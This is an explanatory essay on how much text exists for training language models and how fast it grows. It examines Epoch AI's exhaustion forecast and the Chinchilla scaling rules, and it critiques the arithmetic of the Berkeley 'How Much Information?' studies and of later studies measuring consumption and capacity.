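# How reliable are estimates of the stock and growth of usable training data

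## What is being counted, and why it matters for AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from text that people have written. Developers have trained each generation on more text than the last, but the supply is limited, so researchers have tried to estimate how much exists and when developers will have used it all. The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text fit for training, with an allowance for using text more than once (a token is a piece of text slightly shorter than the average English word). The paper's 80% interval for the year in which models would use all of this text is 2026 to 2032.

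Estimates of the data supply matter to investors because the case for ever larger data centres assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and larger runs need more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers and investors making major investment decisions based on past relationships between scale and performance, and it lists the supply of training data beyond 2030 as an unknown. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts a shortage of suitable pretraining data first in its list of bottlenecks to AI progress. If the shortage will come early, laboratories would need to shift money soon from chips, which have so far received far more of it, to finding or making data. Governments are also concerned about supply. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing now treats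 data as strategic infrastructure, with a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI.

### Text as a model reads it

Forecasts of text exhaustion are about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns most of its general knowledge. The model processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each point. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Later stages use other kinds of data to shape the model's behaviour.

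A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a count of 11 tokens for Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The line has 9 words and 41 characters, including spaces, and each character takes one byte in plain English text. That makes 0.82 words and 3.7 bytes per token, close to the averages of 0.8 words and 4 bytes that Villalobos and colleagues use. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives three-quarters of a word per token and says that counts vary with the model and the language.

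Token counts also depend on the kind of text. Using GPT-4's tokenizer, Villalobos and colleagues found 4.4 characters per token in ordinary web pages but only 2.25 in a collection of mathematics problems. They allow for 2 to 5 bytes per token in their estimate, so a thousand terabytes of plain text could hold anywhere from 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens, even if its size is measured correctly.

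The same paper mistakenly converts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words to about 4.5 tokens, because it multiplies by 0.8 instead of dividing. The correct figure is about 7 tokens, which raises the paper's total for Meta's messaging apps from 165 trillion tokens a year to about 260 trillion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the unit for language models as tokens in one place and words in another, so every figure for those models is uncertain by about a quarter.

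### Why developers want more text

The demand for text rests on scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that predict how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The measure of quality is the loss, roughly how badly the model predicts the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

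L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. Enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term, so if D stays fixed, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β. Lowering that floor requires more text, or text from which the model learns more per token.

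Computing power limits both model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in computation should go to model size. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built models in line with this conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

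Hoffmann and colleagues found that the earlier experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments shrink over a run, for runs of every length. This made the short runs perform worse than they could have and skewed the comparison. When the team matched the schedule to each run, they found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each becoming about 3.2 times larger for ten times the computation. To test this, they used as much computation as Gopher had required to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test.

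Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for compute-optimal training, the split between size and text that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. Combined with the cost of training, the rule gives the text that a budget of C operations calls for:

D = √(20C/6)

Training with a hundred times more computation requires ten times more text. Under the 2020 rule, it would have required about three and a half times more, and few people would now be worried about the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion.

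Those last figures are long extrapolations. The models behind the fit had at most about 16 billion parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues had just two comparable runs at large scale. The ratio has held up well to one kind of check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 tokens per parameter with all three. But the ratio may depend on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. If so, an estimate of how much text developers need cannot be wholly separate from an estimate of its quality.

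### Overtraining

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterward. Each token a model produces takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run, and the savings grow with use. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 214 per parameter, or 11 times the compute-optimal ratio.

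Overtraining by a factor of 11 raised the amount of text needed for the same computation by a factor of only 3.3, the square root of 11. By the rule, Meta would have used that computation to train a model of about 230 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. Small models are overtrained much more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a running table that quotes developers' own reports, Alibaba trained even its smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

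The ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for many recent models because they use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters help process any one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, and that 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. That is 21 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the ratio in Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, or 673 per active parameter, which would be heavy overtraining. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models that use all their parameters for every token, so it does not establish which ratio to use here. For the question of data supply, the relevant figure is the 33 trillion tokens, which is the same either way.

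### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement over "how much data there is" comes from people measuring different things. A stock is the amount in existence at one moment, a flow the amount that people produce, send or receive in a period. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024, and that all the text uploaded so far comes to about 3,100 trillion, including what search engines cannot reach. Anyone who took the year's flow for the stock would be too low by a factor of 6 to 17. Nor does the stock simply grow by the flow, since between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year and some of the pages behind them are gone for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text beside 100,000 trillion that sensors in everyday devices could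 supply *annually*. The two numbers have different units, and their ratio means nothing without a period of years. (The report does add that the difficulty lies in quality and relevance, not in quantity.)

Copies inflate a count just as easily. People receive more than 300 billion emails a day, or around 100 trillion a year, but most are mass mailings. Villalobos and colleagues assume that one in ten is unique and has 50 words, which makes 625 trillion tokens a year. Counting every delivered copy at the same length would give ten times as many tokens but no new text for a model to learn from. Repetition can also inflate estimates of demand, because a developer may run the same text through a model more than once. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on up to 6 trillion tokens. That was 1.5 epochs, or passes through the dataset, so the dataset held only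 about 4 trillion.

Recording equipment could also capture far more data than people actually record with it. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them filmed continuously for a year, they would produce roughly a thousand times more video than the whole web now holds. That figure correctly describes capacity but is almost no help in estimating how much people record. Storage sizes are less misleading, but an archive's size in terabytes can still overstate its text more than tenfold. The average web page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and its layout code and scripts make the page 10 to 20 times larger.

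The hardest distinction to pin down is between text that exists and text that is usable, meaning that it is good enough to improve a model and that the developer can obtain it and has the right to use it. Private chat messages may total more than a quadrillion tokens, but hardly any of them are usable. For public text, the main question is quality, and estimates of how much is good enough have changed a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of 10 trillion tokens, which matches Epoch AI's 2022 estimate. Villalobos and colleagues raised that estimate fivefold in 2024, after other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than collections of books and papers. The safety report also describes models as approaching the 10 trillion limit, although Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 were each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Repeated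 and model-written text can account for some of the excess, but 10 trillion looks too low.

### From raw stock to a date

A date of exhaustion comes at the end of a chain of estimates, and each link can fail on its own:

1. Raw stock: how much text of the chosen kind exists, before any filtering or removal of copies.
2. Growth: how much people add each year, less what disappears.
3. Quality: what share is good enough to improve a model.
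4. Repetition: how many times a developer can train on the same text before it stops helping.
5. Access: what share developers can obtain and may use.
6. Demand: how much text the largest training runs take, and how fast that amount rises.
7. Date of exhaustion: the year in which demand catches up with what the other links leave over.

Villalobos and colleagues started with about 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web (the pages in search engines' indexes). They reduced that figure to account for low-quality text, then raised it because models can train on the same text more than once. They compared the result with demand for training data, which had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. They excluded private text but not public text whose owners refuse to let developers use it.

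*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) summarizes data scarcity as a single ratio, the text available divided by the text that compute-optimal training would require. A ratio below 1 means that text, rather than computing power, is the limit. The paper puts the ratio at around 10% for the next generation of models, on the assumption that they will need about 100 times more computation and so ten times more text. This figure follows only if present training already needs about all the available text, which is what estimates of the stock are supposed to establish.

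Some errors in the chain matter more than others. With demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a twofold error in the stock estimate moves the date by less than ten months, and a tenfold error moves it by a little over two and a half years.

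## How the Berkeley studies added up the world's new information

The best-known early estimates of how much information the world produces come from two studies that Peter Lyman and Hal Varian led at the University of California at Berkeley in 2000 and 2003, well before anyone worried about running out of training text. They counted the items of each kind, multiplied by an average size and subtracted the copies. Current forecasts of when training text will run out use a similar method. Lyman and Varian published most of their inputs, so anyone can redo the arithmetic, and it does not support several of their best-known results.

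### Lesk's first count

Lyman and Varian built on *How Much Information Is There In the World?*, a short 1997 paper by Michael Lesk, a computer scientist then at the research company Bellcore. Lesk wanted to know whether there would soon be enough disks and tapes to store everything. For each medium, he multiplied a count of items or hours by the number of bytes each would take up. For cinema, he assumed that the 4,615 films made in 1989 ran two hours each at 5 megabytes a second, which came to 166 terabytes. Where he had only American figures, he usually multiplied by four, because the United States had about a quarter of the world's economic output. His total, mostly telephone calls, came to a few thousand petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and an exabyte is a million terabytes).

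Text made up very little of the new information. Lesk estimated that people worldwide wrote about 160 terabytes of new text a year (40 trillion tokens at four bytes per token), and that less than 1% of it was professionally written. He reached the American share, 40 terabytes, in two ways. First, he supposed that 40 million office workers each wrote a megabyte a year. Second, he started from the annual paper supply of 38 million tons, which he put at 8,000 terabytes, using 220 pages to the pound and 5,000 bytes to the page. He then assumed that half the pages had text on them and that each existed in 100 copies, which reduced the total to 40 terabytes.

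The two methods seem to agree only because Lesk made an arithmetic error. His figures for paper multiply out to about 84,000 terabytes, so this method gives roughly 400 terabytes of new American text a year, ten times what the other one gives. He made a larger error with photographs. People took 52 billion pictures a year, which comes to 520 terabytes at the 10 kilobytes he allowed for each, but he gave 520,000.

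### From items to exabytes

In October 2000, with money from the storage company EMC, Lyman and Varian (2000), in *How Much Information?*, published a far more detailed count. They wanted to know how much original information people record in a year, and they divided it among paper, film, magnetic media (disks and tapes) and optical discs. For each medium they went through the same steps:

1. Find how many items people produced in the year, from trade associations, government statistics and directories.
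2. Convert each item to bytes, as if someone had digitized it.
3. Reduce the result for copies and for stronger compression, which gives a lower estimate beside the upper one.
4. Add up the media.

The calculation is simple for books, which have good records. UNESCO counted 968,735 new titles a year, which come to about 8 terabytes at 8 megabytes for a compressed scan of 300 pages. Each title counts once, however many copies the publisher prints. Photographs are almost as simple because people rarely copied them. At 5 megabytes each, 82 billion pictures come to 410,000 terabytes, or a tenth of that with stronger compression.

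Hard disks were harder to estimate because nobody keeps a list of what is on them. Lyman and Varian started with the total capacity of the drives that manufacturers shipped and guessed how much of it held original data. They assumed that the owner of a typical new personal computer, which had a 10-gigabyte drive, would put 100 megabytes of original work on it, or 1%. They guessed 35% for departmental servers and 65% for the largest corporate and scientific machines. They used these guesses only in the lower estimate in their summary table. For the upper estimate, they counted all new disk capacity as original content, so personal computers contributed 7,660 terabytes to the lower estimate and 766,000 to the upper.

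The low and high totals for 1999 were 635,480 and 2,120,539 terabytes. Lyman and Varian summarized this range as 1 to 2 exabytes, or about 250 megabytes for every person on earth.

Three years later, with Microsoft Research, Intel and Hewlett-Packard as additional sponsors, Lyman and Varian (2003), in *How Much Information? 2003*, repeated the exercise. They now put 1999 at 2 to 3 exabytes and 2002 at about 5. These are their upper estimates, in terabytes:

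| Medium | 1999, as revised | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1,200 | 1,634 |
| Film | 431,690 | 420,254 |
| Magnetic | 2,779,760 | 4,999,230 |
| Optical | 81 | 103 |
| Total | 3,212,731 | 5,421,221 |

The lower estimate for 2002 was 3.4 exabytes, so "about 5" is near the top of the range. (Lyman and Varian also left paper and film out of that lower total by mistake, but the two would have added only about 2%.)

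The Berkeley researchers said their figure for 1999 was higher because they had identified new sources of information. But the largest addition, 1.12 million terabytes of home recordings on blank VHS cassettes, was already in the 2000 study's detailed chapter on magnetic media, though not in its total. They also changed the upper estimate to count a fifth of disk capacity instead of all of it. Much of the apparent growth from the original 1 to 2 exabytes for 1999 to the 5 exabytes for 2002, a factor of 2.5 to 5, therefore comes from the new definition.

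### Guesses about copies

Lyman and Varian put "[???]" in the text beside each assumption they considered "questionable" and asked readers to send something better. The marks tend to appear beside estimates of how much of a medium holds original material. They assumed 20% for blank videocassettes and blank audio cassettes, 10% for computer tape and, in the upper estimate, 20% for hard disks. These four items make up about 3.2 million of the 5.4 million terabytes for 2002, so about 60% of the total depends on percentages that Lyman and Varian had marked as questionable.

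The assumptions in the second study also no longer supported the 20% figure for hard disks. In 2000, it was the average of guesses about how much of the data on three kinds of computer was original, weighted by each kind's share of disk space: 55% for personal computers, 30% for departmental servers and 15% for the largest machines. In 2003, Lyman and Varian put personal computers at 90% of capacity and servers at 10%. With original data at 1% on personal computers and 35% on servers, the average fell to 4%, or 403,000 terabytes. They used 4% for the lower estimate and kept 20%, or 1,986,000 terabytes, for the upper one. They conceded that the choice "has a strong effect on the final result."

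The underlying problem is that "original" has no clear meaning for much of what people store. A newspaper, in Lyman and Varian's example, exists on paper, on the web and on microfilm, and contains stock prices, advertisements and agency stories that other newspapers also print. They would have preferred to measure only the unique content but had no way to do it. Forecasts of training data still face this problem. Villalobos and colleagues' assumption that one email in ten is unique is the same kind of guess as the 20% for videocassettes, with about as much evidence behind it.

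### The same page in three sizes

Even a perfect count of originals has no single size in bytes. For print, *How Much Information? 2003* gives three sizes for the same pages: a scanned image at 600 dots per inch, the same image after compression, and the words alone as plain text. An ordinary page takes 130 kilobytes as a scan, 26 compressed and 2.5 as text. A year of the world's original print then comes to the following, in terabytes:

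| Type of print | Scanned | Compressed | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 39 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Newspapers | 138 | 28 | 2.7 |
| Office documents | 1,398 | 280 | 28 |
| All print | 1,634 | 327 | 33 |

The choice of format changes the answer fiftyfold, far more than any real change from one year to the next. Lyman and Varian also switched formats between the summaries of their two studies. The upper estimate for print was the compressed size, 240 terabytes, in the first summary and the scanned size, 1,634 terabytes, in the second. Print therefore appears to have grown almost sevenfold between the summaries, although its scanned size rose by 36%.

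Only the words are useful for training a language model. At four bytes per token, the 33 terabytes of plain text come to about 8 trillion tokens, and a year's new books to only about 0.2 trillion. Plain text makes up about six parts in a million of the 5.4 million terabytes for all media. Lyman and Varian usually allowed 2 gigabytes for an hour of home video, which is as much space as 2,700 books take up, so totals like theirs can double without any more text. They acknowledged that their method "measures only the volume of information, not the quality". Lesk also came to have doubts about video. In The Wall Street Journal's *The World's Information Explosion* (2015), he pointed out that people took in just as many pixels before video existed, by looking around.

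The estimate of 8 trillion tokens is uncertain because office documents make up 85% of the print, and Lyman and Varian had no direct count of them. They started with the US National Archives, which takes in about 500,000 cubic feet of records a year. At 200 sheets per cubic foot, that is 100 million pages. The federal government employed 2.3% of American workers, so they divided by 0.023 to get 4.3 billion pages for the whole country, then scaled up to 10.75 billion for the world. But a packet of 500 sheets takes up about a ninth of a cubic foot, so a cubic foot holds more than 4,000 sheets. Even if the archive's boxes were half empty, the estimate for office documents would be about ten times too low. It also covers only the 2% or so of documents that an archive would keep permanently. A year of office writing could be many times larger again, depending on what one counts as worth keeping.

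The second study also changed what it counted as the web. In 2000, Lyman and Varian multiplied 2.5 billion pages by 10 to 20 kilobytes each and got 25 to 50 terabytes. They took 40% of that to be text, which gives 10 to 20 terabytes, or 2.5 to 5 trillion tokens. For the second study, they downloaded about 9,800 randomly chosen websites in full, including images, sound and video, and scaled the result up to 42.8 million web servers. They reported 167 terabytes and concluded that the web had at least tripled, but the two studies had measured different files.

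They also gave that figure a margin of error of 1 terabyte at 95% confidence, which is much too narrow. They sampled 0.023% of all servers but rounded this to 0.02% before dividing. Without the rounding, the same sample gives about 144 terabytes, which differs from their figure by more than 20 times the stated margin.

### Did new information grow by 30% a year?

Lyman and Varian reported that new stored information grew by about 30% a year between 1999 and 2002. Their table shows an increase of 69%, which is 19% a year over three years. They may have calculated the rate over two years instead of three, since 69% over two years is almost exactly 30% a year and they refer to "the past two years" in the same paragraph.

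More than half of the increase came from MiniDV, a small digital cassette for camcorders, which the Berkeley figures put at 1,265,000 terabytes in 2002 but did not include for 1999. The 1999 figures also left out flash memory, audio minidiscs, television series and some other films. Without MiniDV and these other items, the total rises by 28% in three years, or 8.5% a year.

If the rest of the table is right, the true figure lies between 28% and 69%. MiniDV went on sale only in 1998, and sales were still rising quickly in 2002, so a large part of what people recorded on it was added since 1999. Leaving it out therefore understates the growth, but using a starting value of zero overstates it, because people had already bought some of these cassettes by 1999.

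Lyman and Varian's count of MiniDV cassettes suggests a figure near the lower end. They included 230 million camcorder cassettes of every format except VHS, at 2 gigabytes per hour of video. They then added 115 million MiniDV cassettes, which they said made up half of the camcorder market, at 11 gigabytes per hour. They seem to have counted the MiniDV cassettes twice, the second time at more than five times the size. If they had counted each cassette once, at 2 gigabytes per hour, there would be no separate entry for MiniDV.

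Another mistake has the opposite effect, making growth look slower. The hard disk figure in the 1999 column, 926,000 terabytes, is a fifth of the capacity that manufacturers shipped in 2000, which was more than three times what they shipped in 1999. Correcting the year raises growth across all media to 111%, or 28% a year, which happens to be close to what Lyman and Varian claimed. The blank tape figures in that column also describe 2000, so the comparison for magnetic media covers closer to two years than three.

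| What is compared | Total growth | Growth per year, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| All media, upper estimates | 69% | 19% |
| Media counted both times, upper estimates | 28% | 8.5% |
| Media counted both times, lower estimates | 2% | under 1% |
| All media, upper estimates, with disks shipped in 1999 | 111% | 28% |

The lower estimates, which allow more carefully for copies on hard disks, show growth of only 2%. By that measure, the growth of original data on disks barely made up for the decline of video and audio tape.

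Even the growth on disks was largely an assumption. In 2000 Lyman and Varian assumed that the owner of a 10-gigabyte drive would fill 100 megabytes with original work. In 2003 they assumed 200 megabytes on a 20-gigabyte drive. Their estimate of original work doubled because drives had doubled in size and they kept the share at 1%. They had no evidence that people were writing or recording twice as much on their computers. Similarly, an estimate of training text that took a constant fraction of internet traffic or storage would grow as fast as the traffic or storage, even if people wrote no more than before.

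### Telephone calls

Lyman and Varian also estimated how much information people send and receive in calls, broadcasts, email and web pages, most of which they don't usually keep. Their total for 2002 was 17.9 exabytes, more than three times the amount stored, and they included this comparison in their summary of findings. Telephone calls made up 17.3 exabytes of the total, but the telephone figure is about eight times too high because they mistook bits for bytes.

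Digital telephone networks carry speech at 64 kilobits a second, and a byte is eight bits. *How Much Information? 2003* starts from 1.1 billion fixed lines with an average of 3,441 minutes a year each, or 3,785 billion minutes. The calculation should then run:

3,785 billion minutes × 60 seconds × 64,000 bits = 14.5 exabits

14.5 exabits ÷ 8 = 1.8 exabytes

Lyman and Varian's figure of 15 exabytes for fixed-line calls is really the number of exabits, rounded up. Their summary correctly gives the rate as 64 kilobits a second, but their telephone chapter gives it as "64 KB per second", or kilobytes. Their American figure confirms that they used the wrong unit. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, recorded 4,819 billion minutes of fixed-line use in 2001, counting each minute of conversation twice. Half of that at 64 kilobytes a second comes to 9.25 exabytes, exactly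 the figure they report. They made the same error for mobile calls, where 600 billion minutes come to 0.29 exabytes, not the 2.3 they report.

| Flow in 2002 | Reported, in terabytes | Corrected, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-line calls | 15,000,000 | 1,820,000 |
| Mobile calls | 2,300,000 | 290,000 |
| Internet, including email | 532,897 | 532,897 |
| Radio and television | 72,443 | 72,443 |
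| Total | 17,905,340 | 2,710,000 |

The corrected total for flows is about half of the 5.4 exabytes that people stored, which reverses the finding. The total should arguably be higher, because a call carries a separate stream of speech in each direction. In the first study, Lyman and Varian allowed about 0.96 megabytes for a minute of conversation, enough for two streams of 64 kilobits a second. Doubling the corrected figure for calls brings all flows to 4.8 exabytes, still less than the stored total.

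A comparison with earlier work could have exposed the mistake. Lesk had converted bits to bytes correctly in 1997. In 2000, Lyman and Varian estimated that the world's phone calls totaled 7.5 trillion minutes and about 7.2 exabytes a year. Three years later, they estimated half as many minutes but more than twice as many bytes.

The email estimates show how a change of source can look like growth. The first study uses a figure of 610 billion messages a year at 18.5 kilobytes each, or 11,285 terabytes. The second uses 31 billion a day, or over 11 trillion a year, at 59 kilobytes each. After deducting a third for spam, it arrives at 440,606 terabytes, 39 times the earlier total. Email was growing fast, but an 18-fold rise in the number of messages within about three years is hard to believe. The market researchers behind the two figures probably counted differently.

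### "Five exabytes" and all the words ever spoken

The most widely repeated number from the Berkeley work, 5 exabytes for "All words ever spoken by human beings," was an illustration, not a finding. It is the last line of a table in *How Much Information? 2003* that helps readers picture large quantities through examples, such as 5 megabytes for the complete works of Shakespeare. Lyman and Varian credited many of the examples to a web page by Roy Williams of the California Institute of Technology, and they did not show how anyone had calculated this one. By coincidence, 5 exabytes was also their estimate of new stored information for 2002.

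Two weeks after the report came out, Verlyn Klinkenborg wrote in a New York Times column, *Trying to Measure the Amount of Information That Humans Create* (2003), that people had stored about five exabytes in 2002, and that this equalled all the words humans had spoken "since the dawn of time". That phrase is not in the Berkeley table.

A phonetician had already objected on the blog Language Log, calculating that 5 exabytes would be about 8,000 times too small to hold all human speech as audio, which would need around 40,000 exabytes. Boing Boing's *How many bytes to store all human speech, ever?* reprinted the passage. The phonetician allowed that Williams or the Berkeley team might have meant written transcripts, though most languages have never had a written form.

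Transcripts would not fit in 5 exabytes either. Divided equally, that is 46 megabytes for each of the roughly 108 billion people who have ever lived, or about 8 million English words. A person speaking 16,000 words a day would use that up in less than a year and a half. The blogger JonLuca calculated that the text of all speech would take up 518 exabytes. That estimate is deliberately high because it assumes long German words and a full lifetime of talking for everyone, but even a tenth of it would be ten times the Berkeley figure.

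By 2010, the five-exabyte estimate of what people recorded in one year was being cited as the total for all of history, and a claim about spoken words had been broadened to cover every kind of information. Edgar's *Fact-checking the information exa-ggeration* quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, telling shareholders that "exactly five exabytes" were created between the dawn of civilization and 2003, and that people now created as much every two days. Schmidt repeated the comparison at a technology conference in August 2010, according to History of Information's *Eric Schmidt Reports that "Every Two Days We Create as Much Information"*.

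Edgar traced the number back to Language Log's criticism of the newspaper column and asked what measuring a medieval manuscript in bytes could mean. The Berkeley figures alone rule out Schmidt's total of 5 exabytes for all of history up to 2003, since they put the amount stored at 2 to 3 exabytes in 1999 and 5 exabytes in 2002. Lyman and Varian estimated more than 12 exabytes for original recordings on blank videocassettes and camcorder tapes sold since 1998.

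## Counting capacity and consumption instead of new content

After Lyman and Varian, most researchers who measured the world's information stopped trying to separate new content from copies. Some measured consumption, the amount of information people receive, and others measured capacity, the amount the world's devices could store or transmit. Their totals are far larger than Lyman and Varian's and grow at very different rates, so it matters which one a forecaster uses.

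### Words supplied and words received

Counts of consumption are older than the Berkeley studies. In 1983 the communications researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool published estimates of how many words American media supplied each year and how many of them people took in. *Tracking the Flow of Information into the Home* (Neuman, Park and Panek, 2012) reports that Pool found supply growing by 8.8% a year and consumption by only 3.3%. He counted only words, so his figures for television included what people said but not the pictures.

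Neuman and colleagues extended the series to 2005, changing the unit to minutes per household per day and converting print to minutes at a reading speed of 240 words a minute. The typical household had 82 minutes of media available for every minute it consumed in 1960, and 884 by 2005. The gap widened by a little over 5% a year in both studies, despite the change of unit.

Supply in this sense is closer to choice than to new material. It rises with the number of sets in a home as well as the number of stations, so a family that bought another radio added to the supply even though no station broadcast anything extra. The average household went from five radios to eight.

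Consumption is harder to measure because it depends on what people remember. One survey that asked Americans to go through their day hour by hour found 4 minutes of radio listening, while commercial ratings based on diaries and mechanical devices found 80 minutes. People who have the radio on while they cook or drive tend to report only the cooking or driving. Neuman and colleagues thought the difference mattered little for their purpose because both sources show a similar steep decline. That agreement supports the growth rate, but an estimate of the total could still be wrong by a factor of 20.

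### The same day in hours, words and bytes

In *How Much Information? 2009*, Bohn and Short (2009) estimated how much information Americans received outside work in 2008. For each medium, they multiplied the number of users by the hours each spent on it and the words or bytes received per hour. If three people watch one television, the broadcast is counted three times. If someone answers email while watching television, both the email and the broadcast are counted.

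The totals were 1.27 trillion hours, 10,845 trillion words and 3.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). For the average person, that meant 11.8 hours, about 100,500 words and 34 gigabytes a day. The ranking of media depends heavily on the unit:

| Medium | Share of hours | Share of words | Share of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 41.6% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Radio | 18.8% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
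| Computer, except games | 16.4% | 27.0% | 0.2% |
| Computer games | 7.9% | 2.4% | 54.6% |
| Telephone | 6.2% | 5.2% | 0.04% |
| Print | 5.1% | 8.6% | 0.02% |
| Recorded music | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Films in cinemas | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9.8% |

Computer games come first in bytes but sixth in words. Print comes fourth in words and last in bytes.

Even the ranking of media by bytes depends on a choice about compression. In *Measuring Consumer Information*, Bohn and Short explain that they counted television at its transmission rate, after compression that often discards detail. A console generates its pictures during play, so for games they estimated the rate that lossless compression would require. Their totals imply an average of about 44 megabits a second for games and 5 for television.

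Bohn and Short also say that television companies compress their signals by 50 to 1 or more. At 50 to 1, a game on an Xbox 360 would need about 13 megabits a second. If every game had run at that rate, games would have totaled 0.6 zettabytes, half as much as television, and would no longer have ranked first.

Bohn and Short were open about how little bytes reveal about importance. They compared Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which they supposed Americans had read a billion times, with an episode of the television series *Heroes*, which had 10 million viewers. The speech leads by a factor of 100 in audience. In bytes the episode leads by a factor of nearly 4,000, since each viewing takes 500 megabytes and each reading takes 1,293 bytes. (They put the factor at 2,000, apparently because they doubled the number of readings twice.)

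At 0.8 words per token, the words that Americans received in 2008 came to about 13,600 trillion tokens, more than four times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the text ever uploaded to the internet. But nearly all of this is repetition, because a program with 20 million viewers adds its script to the total 20 million times.

Consumption also grows slowly, because people have limited time. Bohn and Short estimate that the bytes Americans received grew by 5.4% a year from 1980 to 2008. Population growth accounted for about 1 percentage point of this, longer hours per person for 1.7, and more bytes per hour for 2.8. Over the same period, the capacity of electronics to process bytes grew by at least 30% a year.

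The number of words rose from Pool's 4,500 trillion in 1980 to 10,845 trillion in 2008, or 3.2% a year. Some of that rise may come from a change of method. Pool reduced his figures for television and some other media because people often pay only partial attention to them. Bohn and Short had no basis for a similar reduction, so they counted every word that reached people's eyes or ears.

### What the world's devices could hold

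*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) measures the capacity of devices rather than how people used them. It covers 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones. For each one, it multiplies the number of devices by the performance of a typical device. It estimates that the world could store 2.6 exabytes in 1986 and 295 exabytes in 2007, which is growth of about 25% a year.

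A quantity that grows 25% a year increases more than ninefold in a decade, while one that grows 3.2% a year, the rate Bohn and Short's figures imply for words received, increases by little more than a third. Neither rate measures how fast people produce new text.

Capacity can itself mean several things. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, use an example with four people whose internet connections run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits a second:

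- Installed capacity is the sum of the four speeds, 10 megabits a second.
- Consumption multiplies each speed by the share of the day that the person spends online. The first user reports three hours and contributes 1 × 3/24, or 0.125. The second reports two hours and contributes 2 × 2/24, or 0.167. All four come to about 0.5 megabits a second.
- Actual traffic multiplies each speed by the share of the day in which data is really moving. The first connection is busy 1% of the time and contributes 0.01, and the third is busy 7% of the time and contributes 0.21. All four come to about 0.3 megabits a second.

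Traffic is lower than consumption here because people spend much of their time online reading pages that have already loaded. Traffic can also exceed consumption, for instance when someone downloads films and never watches them.

The differences were much larger for the real internet. Hilbert and López calculate that traffic in 2007 would have been 13.6 zettabytes if every subscriber had used the full advertised speed 24 hours a day. People reported using the internet for 1.6 hours a day, which reduces the figure to 0.9 zettabytes. The main long-distance networks carried about 0.068 zettabytes, one two-hundredth of the installed capacity.

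For storage, Hilbert and López could report only installed capacity, because they found no reliable statistics on how full the world's disks were. They therefore counted an empty disk the same as a full one, whereas Lyman and Varian had guessed how much of each disk held original work. Bohn told The Wall Street Journal that researchers in this field must make "a bunch of heroic assumptions" because the data they would like will never exist.

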